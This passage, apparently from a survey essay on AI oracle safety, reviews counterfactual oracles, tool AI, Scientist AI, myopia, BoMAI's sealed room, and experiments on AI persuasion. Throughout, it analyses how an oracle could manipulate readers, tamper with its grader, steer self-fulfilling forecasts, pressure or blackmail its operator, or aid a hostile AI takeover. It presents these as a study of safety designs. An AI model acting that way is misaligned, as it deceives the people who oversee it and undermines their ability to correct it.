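Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the proper scoring rule but apply it only when the forecast can't influence the event. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The owners ask a question, and the oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
2. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, an erasure event occurs. The answer stays hidden from people, and an automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
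3. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise.

One simple choice of rule is $S = 2Fo - o^2$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of erasure and $\mu = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$ be the expected value of $F$ when an erasure event $E$ occurs. The oracle's expected reward is then

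$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \varepsilon\,(2\mu o - o^2) = \varepsilon\,[\,\mu^2 - (o-\mu)^2\,].$$

The term $(o-\mu)^2$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $o = \mu$. The best answer is therefore the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. This derivation requires that $\mu$ not depend on $o$, which is true because an answer that nobody sees can't change the outcome.

In the share example, a forecast of zero now earns nothing. If people read it, the reward is zero, even if the company then collapses. If an erasure event occurs, the company carries on and its shares average $40, so the forecast of zero scores 0, while a forecast of 40 would score 1,600 on average. Persuading people to release the oracle also gains it nothing, because its reward is already fixed by the time they read the message.

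The oracle must not be able to predict the erasure. If it knew that people were about to read its answer, it would earn zero whatever it said and would have no reason to be accurate. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends a similar precaution for machine learning in general: wait until the system has answered, then choose at random which answers to grade. If the system can't predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between the graded questions and the rest, so a system that does well on the graded questions should also do well on the others.

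Grading a single number this way also leaves the oracle very little freedom, because only one number earns the best expected score, whereas many summaries of the ten-finding report were equally accurate. But the incentive to report that number is weak when erasure is rare. With an erasure probability of 1 in 100, answering 6.1 instead of 6 lowers the oracle's expected reward by only 0.0001. A pure reward-maximiser would still answer 6. But if training had left the oracle with a slight preference for readers to see higher numbers, it would shift its answer 99 times as far as it would if half of all answers were erased.

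The owners can ask for any number of forecasts at once by adding the scores together. They can also ask which outcome is most likely, and how likely it is. With the same scoring rule, naming an outcome with a 60 per cent chance would earn an expected score of 0.36, and naming one with a 20 per cent chance would earn 0.04, so the oracle would name the likelier outcome and report its true probability.

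### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If people did see it, the company's profit became 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned only from erasure events.

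Its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. One company makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast. The counterfactual oracle correctly learns to say 6, and when people read that, the profit becomes

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

Every published profit likewise ends up 30 per cent above the forecast. If all 26 companies came up equally often, the average squared error on published answers would level off at about 19 as training continued. The forecasts would still rank the companies correctly, so they would not mislead an investor who only wanted to know which company was the most profitable.

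Now suppose the designers graded the oracle on published results instead, and penalised it by the square of its error. For the same company, a published forecast $o$ leads to a profit of $4.2 + 0.6o$. If the oracle first forecast 6, it would see a profit of 7.8. It would then forecast 7.8 and see 8.88, and after more rounds it would settle at 10.5, which is exactly right because $4.2 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

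The result depends heavily on which proper rule the designers choose. The penalty $-(F-o)^2$ equals $2Fo - o^2 - F^2$, so it differs from the derivation's rule, $2Fo - o^2$, only by the term $F^2$. The oracle can't affect $F$ when its answer is hidden, so both rules reward the same forecast. Once answers are published, the oracle can affect $F$, and the derivation's rule gives a score of $8.4o + 0.2o^2$, which keeps rising with the forecast. A forecast of 100 would produce a profit of only 64.2 but score 2,840, while the accurate forecast of 10.5 would score about 110. Designers therefore can't assume that a rule that works on hidden answers will also work on published ones.

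With the squared penalty, the oracle graded on published results is the more accurate of the two for this company, and its influence does little harm because the company has only one fixed point. The bank has three, so an oracle graded on published results could favour whichever one earned it the best score.

### Which world the answer describes

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. Once people read the reply, the premise that nobody reads it is false, and they knew it would be when they asked. The investor who reads "6" wants to know what the company will earn now that investors have read "6", which is 7.8.

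This objection has less force when people want a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead them to prevent the harm. Suppose the city has an 80 per cent chance of running short of water in August, and the water board will cut that to 10 per cent if it reads a forecast of 50 per cent or more. An oracle graded on what happens after people read its forecast has no accurate answer. If its forecast is below 50 per cent, the true chance is 80 per cent, and if the forecast is higher, the true chance is 10 per cent. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it gives a forecast of 80 per cent. The board then acts on the forecast, and the city probably has enough water.

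For questions where people want to know what will happen after they read the answer, Heitzig suggests reporting a range instead of a single number. A rule fixed in advance determines the range, so the oracle never chooses between fixed points. The rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no information, then adds the outcomes that would follow if people read and acted on the values already in the range, and stops when this adds nothing new. For the company with an unpublished profit of 6, this gives a range of 6 to 10.5, provided that the reaction to a published range always falls within the reactions to the individual numbers in it. People can act on any number in that range and the profit will still fall inside it.

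If the chance of a run on the bank is 30 per cent when nobody publishes a forecast, the range would be 10 to 30 per cent. It leaves out the fixed points at 60 and 90 per cent because repeatedly updating the forecast from 30 would not lead to them. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every fixed point, but here it would run from 10 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use to depositors. Both versions require the oracle to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because only the published answer has an outcome to check against. The oracle would also have to model its readers' reactions closely, which is the skill that manipulation requires.

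A smaller problem is that a real erasure differs from a world in which nobody asked. If traders expect a forecast every Monday and one week it is missing, some may sell because they fear that the owners are hiding bad news. The counterfactual oracle would correctly predict the price after that reaction, so the answers people read would include the effect of a missing forecast even though the forecast wasn't missing. The owners could reduce this effect by making clear that erasures are random, or by not announcing when they ask a question.

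### Why nobody may ask again

When an erasure event occurs, people have no answer and may want to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that they must not, because the first oracle could foresee them doing so and would then predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer.

Suppose the second oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for the company from the experiment, and this forecast leads to a profit of 7.8. The first oracle, graded on that outcome, would then forecast about 7.8. When people do read the first oracle's answer, the profit becomes about 8.9. If the owners always kept asking new oracles until they got an answer, every oracle would be predicting the effect of the next one's forecast, and the answers would settle at 10.5, so hiding them would have achieved nothing. In the bank example, the oracles could settle on 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and the reward would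 not determine which.

An owner can forbid a second question within one organisation, but can't stop a rival from asking another oracle the same question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that making a predictor ignore the direct effects of its own prediction is probably not enough, because it can still affect the world indirectly through other AI systems. The paper therefore suggests making the system predict a world that contains no powerful AI. This would remove the problem, but in an economy that relied heavily on AI, the forecasts could be far from what actually happens.

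### What the automatic grader needs

Armstrong and O'Rourke emphasise that the answers people read are only as good as the grading of the answers they don't read. Every question therefore needs an outcome that a machine can measure and that occurs even when the answer stays hidden. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure event, without having seen the forecast. If the water board asks how much new pumps would reduce leakage, it must be willing to install them without hearing the answer.

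The grader also has to be secure. A counterfactual oracle can't gain by persuading a reader to tamper with the rain gauge, because nobody reads the answers that are graded. But it would still gain from an answer that corrupted the grader. A program that only subtracts one number from another would be hard to corrupt this way. If another AI graded long written answers, the oracle would have a reason to manipulate that AI.

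Learning from erased answers is slow. If one answer in every hundred is erased, the operators would need to ask a million questions to get 10,000 graded examples. They could erase answers more often, which would leave them fewer to read, or first train the oracle on past events whose outcomes it had not seen. They would also do better to leave published answers out of the training data than to record them as zeros, since a system trained on 99 uninformative zeros for every real score might learn the wrong lesson.

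### Two ways to build the same incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse the design with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions, the world and its reward affect one another. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward, so the oracle has both a way to influence the world and a reason to do it.

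Their counterfactual oracle uses a biased coin flip to choose between two modes. In "read mode", people read the answer and the reward is always zero, which removes the arrow from the world to the reward. In "reward mode", the oracle can earn a reward but nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world.

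Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This suits a yes-or-no question, but for a share price it would favour the most likely price over the average. If a share had a 40 per cent chance of ending at exactly zero and would otherwise end at one of many prices around $40, this reward would favour an answer of zero, even though nobody had influenced the price. A proper scoring rule for a number would favour the average, about $24.

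*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* represents the design in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. The two modes are a procedure for reaching the goal shown in the diagram.

Holtman also uses two diagrams, but they describe different stages of the system's reasoning. The system builds a model of how the world works from real-world observations. It then chooses its answer by planning in an altered version of that model, in which people always see a blank screen, and shows that answer to real people. The erasures happen only inside the planning model, so the owners never lose an answer.

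The drawback is that the system has to predict the effects of a blank screen it may never have observed. The random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design supply those observations. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, the system could learn how share prices behave without a price forecast from weeks when people asked only about rainfall. This works if the rainfall forecast told investors nothing about the shares, so those weeks would be a poor guide for a company that sells umbrellas. Holtman also repeats the warning about second oracles, which applies whether the blank screen is real or imagined.

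These diagrams show what would earn a system the most reward, and the analysis assumes that the system pursues that reward. The diagrams don't show whether training would produce such a system.

### Removing the incentive without hiding answers

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a remedy that doesn't need hidden answers. In Hudson's setting, a person asks an AI what would follow from each of several actions and then chooses one. An AI scored only for accuracy would gain by steering the person towards the most predictable action. Hudson instead has several AIs make the forecasts and scores them against one another, so that one AI's gain is another's loss. If two AIs forecast equally well, each expects to draw whichever action the person takes, so neither gains by steering the choice. In a simple simulated environment, this training improved both the forecasts' accuracy and the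 person's decisions, and it could remove manipulative behaviour the AIs had already learned.

The AIs need to be about equally well informed. If one AI knew far more than its rival about pumps but no more about pipes, it would expect a bigger lead from a decision to replace the pumps, so it would again have a reason to influence the water board. Hudson's scheme has the advantage that people can use every answer and grade it against what really happens.

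Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to remove the incentive during training. They would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never adjust it based on what happened after people used its answers. The predictor could still estimate what would follow if people read a particular forecast, by treating its publication as one more event to reason about. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a separate program would choose among them using written criteria that people could audit. For the bank, one criterion might be to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would mean publishing 10 per cent rather than 90. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this system would openly steer the outcome, but by a rule people had chosen.

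## Whether an oracle without goals would still manipulate

A counterfactual oracle still tries to earn a reward, but its design ensures that influencing readers doesn't help it do so. Some writers think builders could make a system that predicts or informs without trying to achieve anything. Such a system would have no reason to influence its readers, even if it understood them perfectly.

### Tool AI

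Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) that an AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. The software isn't trying to maximise anything, so Karnofsky sees no reason for it to trick the driver. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique.

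Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that share a first step, calculating which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers who can separate the two steps can always choose to build the tool. Karnofsky thinks they can separate them in almost all existing software, and probably in very capable AI as well. He objects that earlier writing on oracles assumed people would have to confine an agent with its own goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces his idea to a 2011 discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn.

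One reader noticed an ambiguity in the step that predicts outcomes. The program could predict what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if it displayed that plan. Suppose the water board asks how to cut leakage, and the program considers three things it could display (the figures are invented):

| What the program displays | Cut in leakage if the board adopts the plan | Chance that the board adopts it | Expected cut from displaying it |
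|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the pumps | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Repair the worst valves | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Replace all the pumps, with an exaggerated warning of failure | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |

If a program ranks plans by the cut they would achieve if adopted, the exaggerated warning doesn't improve a plan's rank, because the pumps work equally well with or without it. A program that ranks displays by their expected effect would choose the warning. That program is an agent whose actions are messages, although its code might differ from the tool's by only a line or two. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on programmers being able to control which of the two predictions their system makes.

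### Deciding what to show

Holden Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the result of every possible action, picks the best one and reports it to the user. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answers that this sketch leaves out the difficult parts.

No program could go through every possible action. Even for Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a solution, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. On harder problems, a planner would have to settle for a good answer, and which one it found would depend partly on which answers its search method could easily generate, as well as on what the user wanted.

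Reporting the answer is also difficult. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expects that after taking a dozen such answers on faith, users would demand plans they could understand. The program would then have to model the user, predict how accurate the user's beliefs would be after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis.

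The designers also have to define what makes one explanation better than another. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers scored explanations by how good the result was for the patient, the program might instead tell a lie that helps the patient.

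This is a strong objection to a tool that tailors its explanations to each user, but a weaker one to a tool with a fixed display. A table that gives the cost, leakage and building time of every plan needs no model of the board. But the engineers must know beforehand which columns matter, and they may not know this for a plan they could not have invented. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small mistake in defining a good explanation could be dangerous, and that writing the definition takes much the same skill as specifying an agent's goals. He doesn't show that a program choosing the most accurate explanation would deceive anyone.

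### One right answer to every question

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a modern version of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI must have intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities.

They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, has no such preference if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to what actually happened. A classifier whose designers make one category count double does have one. Suppose a program estimates the chance of a flood and the designers double the weight on floods. If the true chance is $q$, the estimate with the best expected score is

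$$p = \frac{2q}{1+q},$$

so a true chance of 30 per cent becomes an estimate of about 46 per cent. The designers may want that caution, but readers would be getting a slanted number.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that would explain the observations, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then estimates how likely an answer is to a question by using all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Each question and answer pair has only one correct probability under the world model, so a perfectly trained system has no choice about what to output. The ten-finding report, by contrast, left an oracle free to choose among 1,024 accurate summaries.

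A real system would only approximate the correct probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes estimating the size of the errors, and argues that more computing power would reliably reduce them. Random errors would do little to manipulate anyone, but errors that consistently favoured one outcome would be dangerous, and limiting the average size of the errors would not rule these out.

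The design also doesn't stop people from using the system to manipulate others. A political campaign could ask which of 50 slogans is most likely to change a voter's mind, and an accurate answer would be useful for propaganda. As with any oracle, someone could also turn it into an agent by automatically carrying out its answers. To reduce these risks, the proposal has the system estimate the chance that an answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if the chance is too high.

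Another difficulty is that an oracle's answer can affect the event it predicts. In the earlier bank example, "What is the chance of a run?" has a single correct answer only if the question specifies what depositors will have read. The later design by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allows questions to specify this.

### Why training data can't settle the matter

Karnofsky could point to the line of code where a tool stops and an agent continues, but developers of modern AI systems write very little of a system's behaviour by hand. They adjust a large network until it does well on its training examples, and several different internal processes may do equally well. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on or another that fitted the training just as well.

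*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recounts a well-known example from a video game, in which researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but "collect the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour throughout training.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, apply this reasoning to a predictor trained on past events. None of its predictions affected those events, so the training data contain no example of an oracle influencing what it predicts. Once people read its answers, it might behave in at least two ways: a "consequence-blind" oracle ignores the effects of its prediction, while a "consequence-aware" oracle considers them when choosing what to predict. Both would have made the same predictions about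 the past, so a perfect training record does not distinguish them.

Rubi and Johannes give a case with two self-confirming predictions. If the oracle says that event A has an 80 per cent chance, people react in a way that makes this true, and the same happens if it says 30 per cent. Under the quadratic score from the bank example, a self-confirming forecast of $p$ earns an expected score of

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

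which is 0.68 for 80 per cent and 0.58 for 30 per cent. An oracle that chose its forecast to earn the best score would say 80, because that outcome is easier to predict. An oracle that simply reported its honest estimate would have no preference between the two. Some other feature of its reasoning, such as which forecast it happened to consider first, would decide which of them people read.

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter. Both oracles have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also work out which number to announce. This extra work never improves the score during training, so the honest reporter may be easier to learn. Rubi and Johannes also think complete blindness to consequences is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

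An oracle that predicts an imaginary world may still take the real one into account. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who argues about whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows that neither exists, but may still choose the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, while choosing its words for their effect on the real people who do.

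### Looking past the current question

An oracle is myopic if it optimizes only its score on the current question. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle probably has to be myopic to be safe. A non-myopic oracle could give up some accuracy today to get easier questions later. Suppose the water board asks one question a day for 100 days, and the oracle typically scores 0.6 on droughts and 0.9 on the next day's rain. A poor answer today might score only 0.2 but persuade the board to ask about rain instead of droughts from then on. The oracle would lose 0.4 today and gain 0.3 on each of the other 99 days, nearly 30 in total.

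An oracle that tried to minimise its total error would instead have an incentive to get people to stop asking questions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle can also make questions easier by changing the world, since things it controls are easy to predict.

One reader thought that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. Rubi and Johannes replied that myopia is more likely than not with the training they describe, but that nothing in the training pushes towards it and nobody can yet test for it.

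The training method makes a difference. A commenter on another post imagined a method that leaves a system unchanged after each success and scrambles it completely after each failure. After a long time, this would probably produce a system that somehow arranges to keep succeeding. Gradient descent, the usual method, instead adjusts the network a little at a time to reduce the error on the current example, so a habit of sacrificing accuracy now for an advantage later would tend to disappear. The commenter accepted this and later withdrew the argument as it applied to common learning methods.

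However, gradient descent can only correct behaviour that increases the current error. If two answers are equally accurate, preferring the one that leads to easier questions doesn't increase the error, so training doesn't correct the preference. Another commenter suggested that systems that look beyond the current episode might also be simpler or easier for training to find, in which case they could arise even though nothing rewarded them.

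Even a myopic oracle might accept a slightly worse score to help similar systems. This kind of cooperation defeated Christiano's scheme for proofs. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that consider only what their answers cause, but point out that oracles that consider more than that would behave identically on past data.

### Wei Dai's list of remaining problems

The erasure design is meant to avoid these problems by training the system on cases where nobody read the answer. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai explains that the design amounts to online supervised learning. The system keeps learning during use, from correct answers that people or machines produce without influence from its predictions, and each erasure event is a randomly chosen training case.

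Wei Dai thought at first that this ruled out self-confirming predictions and cheating on the score, as long as a simple, secure program compared the prediction with the correct answer. He later added a note saying that he had changed his mind. Alex Turner, another forum member, had objected that the score comes from a physical computer, which the system might find a way to influence. The discussion that followed distinguished three things a trained system might be trying to do:

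- It might try to make the grading computer record a small error, in which case it would tamper with the computer if it could.
- It might try to make the real difference between its prediction and the correct answer small. It would leave the grader alone, but it could still gain by changing the facts to fit the prediction.
- It might try to make that difference small while treating the correct answer as something it can't affect, even if it could.

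Only the last of the three is safe, and all three behave identically in training as long as no opportunity to cheat arises. One participant called the safe one a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to find. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that advanced AI systems have shown weak forms of tampering in artificial tests, which is some evidence that the concern is realistic. Those systems were agents with more ways to act than an oracle that returns one number, so the tests give little evidence about how often such an oracle would try to tamper.

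Wei Dai also lists problems that the design doesn't address. When the world changes, the system may perform badly, and possibly cause harm, until it has learned from new cases. If it can't predict people exactly, its approximation of a person may behave like someone with inhuman values. It might conclude that it is probably inside a simulation whose operators will one day alter its training signal, and so give the answers it expects them to reward. Wei Dai therefore thinks *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* is wrong, or at least misleading, when it claims that its two designs are safe.

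### Text written by a future AI

Another problem on Wei Dai's list is that a hostile AI or government might one day control the oracle's training data or reward. An oracle that foresaw this might give answers that help the hostile party.

Suppose the oracle's honest answer would score 0.9 normally and 0 if a hostile AI had taken over the grader. A message that helps the hostile AI would score 1 after a takeover. If that message would score 0 without a takeover, it would have the higher expected score only if the chance of a takeover exceeded about 47 per cent. If the oracle could hide the same help in an answer that scored 0.89 normally, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. The oracle would still have to guess what the future AI would want it to say.

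The most direct protection is to ask questions that people can grade quickly. If the operators check a rainfall forecast next week, a future AI has only a week to appear and take control of the rain gauge, compared with decades for a question about the year 2050.

A text predictor with no goals can still produce what a hostile AI would write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a language model trained only to predict human writing has no goals, but if a prompt describes a person with goals, the model writes what that person would probably have written. The same applies to prompts that imply an AI author. Someone might ask such a model for the most influential paper on AI safety from 2045. If the model gave a 20 per cent chance that a hostile AI system wrote that paper, about one request in five would produce a paper of the kind such a system would write. Over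 ten independent requests, the chance of receiving at least one would be about 89 per cent. Even though the model would only be predicting accurately, its readers would face text that a skilled manipulator might have written.

The danger of that text depends on the model's ability. Today's models could only imitate what people imagine a superintelligence would write. A predictor would be far more dangerous, and far more useful, if it could work out what a real superintelligence would write.

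One response is to request text from the present or the near future, when a human author is more likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests predicting a world with no powerful AI, which would also help. Scientist AI instead separates "somebody wrote this" from "this is true". Its training treats a sentence in a document as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the system then weighs possible reasons, including an intent to deceive. Its users would ask how likely a claim is to be true instead of asking for the next page of a document. This would remove the hostile author from the answer if the system estimated truth well, but people would have to supply specific claims for it to judge or let it generate them.

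### An agent in a sealed room

Another approach keeps the goal but limits its scope. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any time remaining.

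The agent chooses its messages to maximize its reward in the current episode. The operator reads them during the episode, but they can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the agent's reward, even if it knows exactly how to get that power.

The agent still has to learn how its world works, and it could get this subtly wrong. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, and that an operator could alter that cell after leaving. If nobody had ever altered the cell, this theory and the correct one would both fit everything the agent had seen. Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour theories that need little memory during an episode, reasoning that a theory in which the outside world matters needs more memory. If each extra memory cell halves a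 theory's starting probability, a theory that needs ten more cells starts out about a thousandth as probable.

They prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will almost certainly come to rely only on harmless theories. The proof assumes that accurate but dangerous theories need more memory. As evidence, they show that among successful programs on a public set of test environments, those for larger environments tended to use more memory. That supports the general idea, but these programs are very different from the theories a superintelligence might form. The agent would also need an impractical amount of computation. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that the result covers only the long run and that only informal arguments cover the period before then.

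The agent still has a reason to manipulate the operator in the room, because the operator decides the reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The rule that opening the door ends the episode also gives the agent an incentive to keep the operator inside. In an episode of 20 messages, each worth up to 1, an agent that truthfully tells the operator after the fifth message to leave and deal with an urgent fault can earn at most 5, while one that says the fault can wait can earn up to 20.

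Cohen and colleagues do not count deception of this kind as a dangerous failure, because the agent seeks no power outside the room. They conclude that people can keep adjusting the procedure until it works, an approach that would be inadequate if a failure threatened human existence. If a proposal fails outside the room, the operators learn from it, and in the next episode they can ask for the best argument against the new proposal. This works only if people notice the failures in time. If the agent convinced an operator that a flawed pump design was sound, the city might build the pump before anyone found the flaw, even though the agent gained nothing from its construction.

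They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten some disaster outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. That would protect an operator who recognises the threat and sticks to doing nothing, but not one who carries out a harmful instruction without knowing what it does.

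For simple tasks, an automatic grader could replace the operator, leaving no one to persuade. Cohen and colleagues keep a human operator because no program can yet judge whether an argument is good or a research plan is promising.

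## How well readers resist persuasion, alone and with a second AI

The agent in Cohen and colleagues' sealed room gains by convincing its operator, as does any oracle that people grade by reading its answers. The danger depends on how well readers resist, and writers on oracles disagree about that. Armstrong regards social engineering as the oracle's most dangerous tool. Sceptics reply that AI systems shift opinions by only a few points in experiments, that this influence may level off, and that a careful reader can always decline to act. Researchers have measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but never with a superintelligence or a trained gatekeeper.

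### AI against skilled human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

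| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
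| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written instead. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be chance. The researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, so that it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

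The slowed AI wrote less than a fifth as much per reply, but its persuasive effect fell only from about 14 points to about 10. This is some evidence that limiting an oracle's output would make it less persuasive but leave most of the effect. Similarly, in the earlier example, cutting the choice from 1,024 summaries to 32 left most of the oracle's gain.

The fourth experiment measured what people did. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People will therefore act on what an AI tells them, at least when doing so costs them no more than £1.

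### Why persuasion may have limits

The sceptics' best evidence is how quickly the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also vanished when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. An oracle's advice might therefore lose more than half its effect on a water board that waited a month before voting, provided members did not reread it or ask the oracle again in the meantime.

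Readers also have limited time. If AI systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, a much faster system may gain little, because people can't read any faster. In the main experiments, an AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about eight minutes to read that, and also has to type replies. A superintelligence could choose its facts better, but it could not fit many more of them into the same time.

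More computing power did not help much either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive, so a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points if the trend held. Among models that companies had already trained extensively for public use, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average, though Armstrong worries that an oracle would find each gatekeeper's particular weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that some theories of communication predict hard limits on how far people can be moved, and few people outside a paid survey may want a long, demanding conversation about politics.

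Finally, a participant loses nothing by changing an opinion about policy, whereas a gatekeeper who breaks a rule can lose a job. Most participants in these studies had no reason to resist and no warning that anyone would try to persuade them.

These points are reasons to doubt that an oracle could talk anyone into anything, but small effects can still change decisions. Suppose each of nine board members has an independent 20 per cent chance of voting to connect the oracle to the pumps. A majority would vote for it about 2 per cent of the time. If the oracle raised each member's chance by 13 percentage points, to 33 per cent, a majority would vote for it about 14 per cent of the time. Points on a scale of agreement aren't chances of voting, so these figures only illustrate how a group decision can magnify a modest influence on each member. A stricter voting rule would limit this effect. If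 the proposal needed seven of the nine votes, it would pass less than 1 per cent of the time even with the oracle's influence.

The evidence about size and speed also concerns systems that persuade by presenting many facts. We can infer little from it about a system that could work out which single fact would matter most to a reader.

### What makes a message persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues, varying the models' instructions and training. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was giving people facts and evidence. It shifted their views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and techniques borrowed from canvassers did worse than that basic instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated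 with a further shift of 0.3 points.

The models were also more persuasive in conversation, moving people by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a single 200-word message. This supports the 2012 paper's advice to avoid long exchanges with an oracle, although a single message had most of the effect.

One experiment is close to the earlier example of an oracle picking the best of 1,024 accurate summaries. The researchers trained a program on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view. A model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This made freely available models about 2.3 points more persuasive. One small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model.

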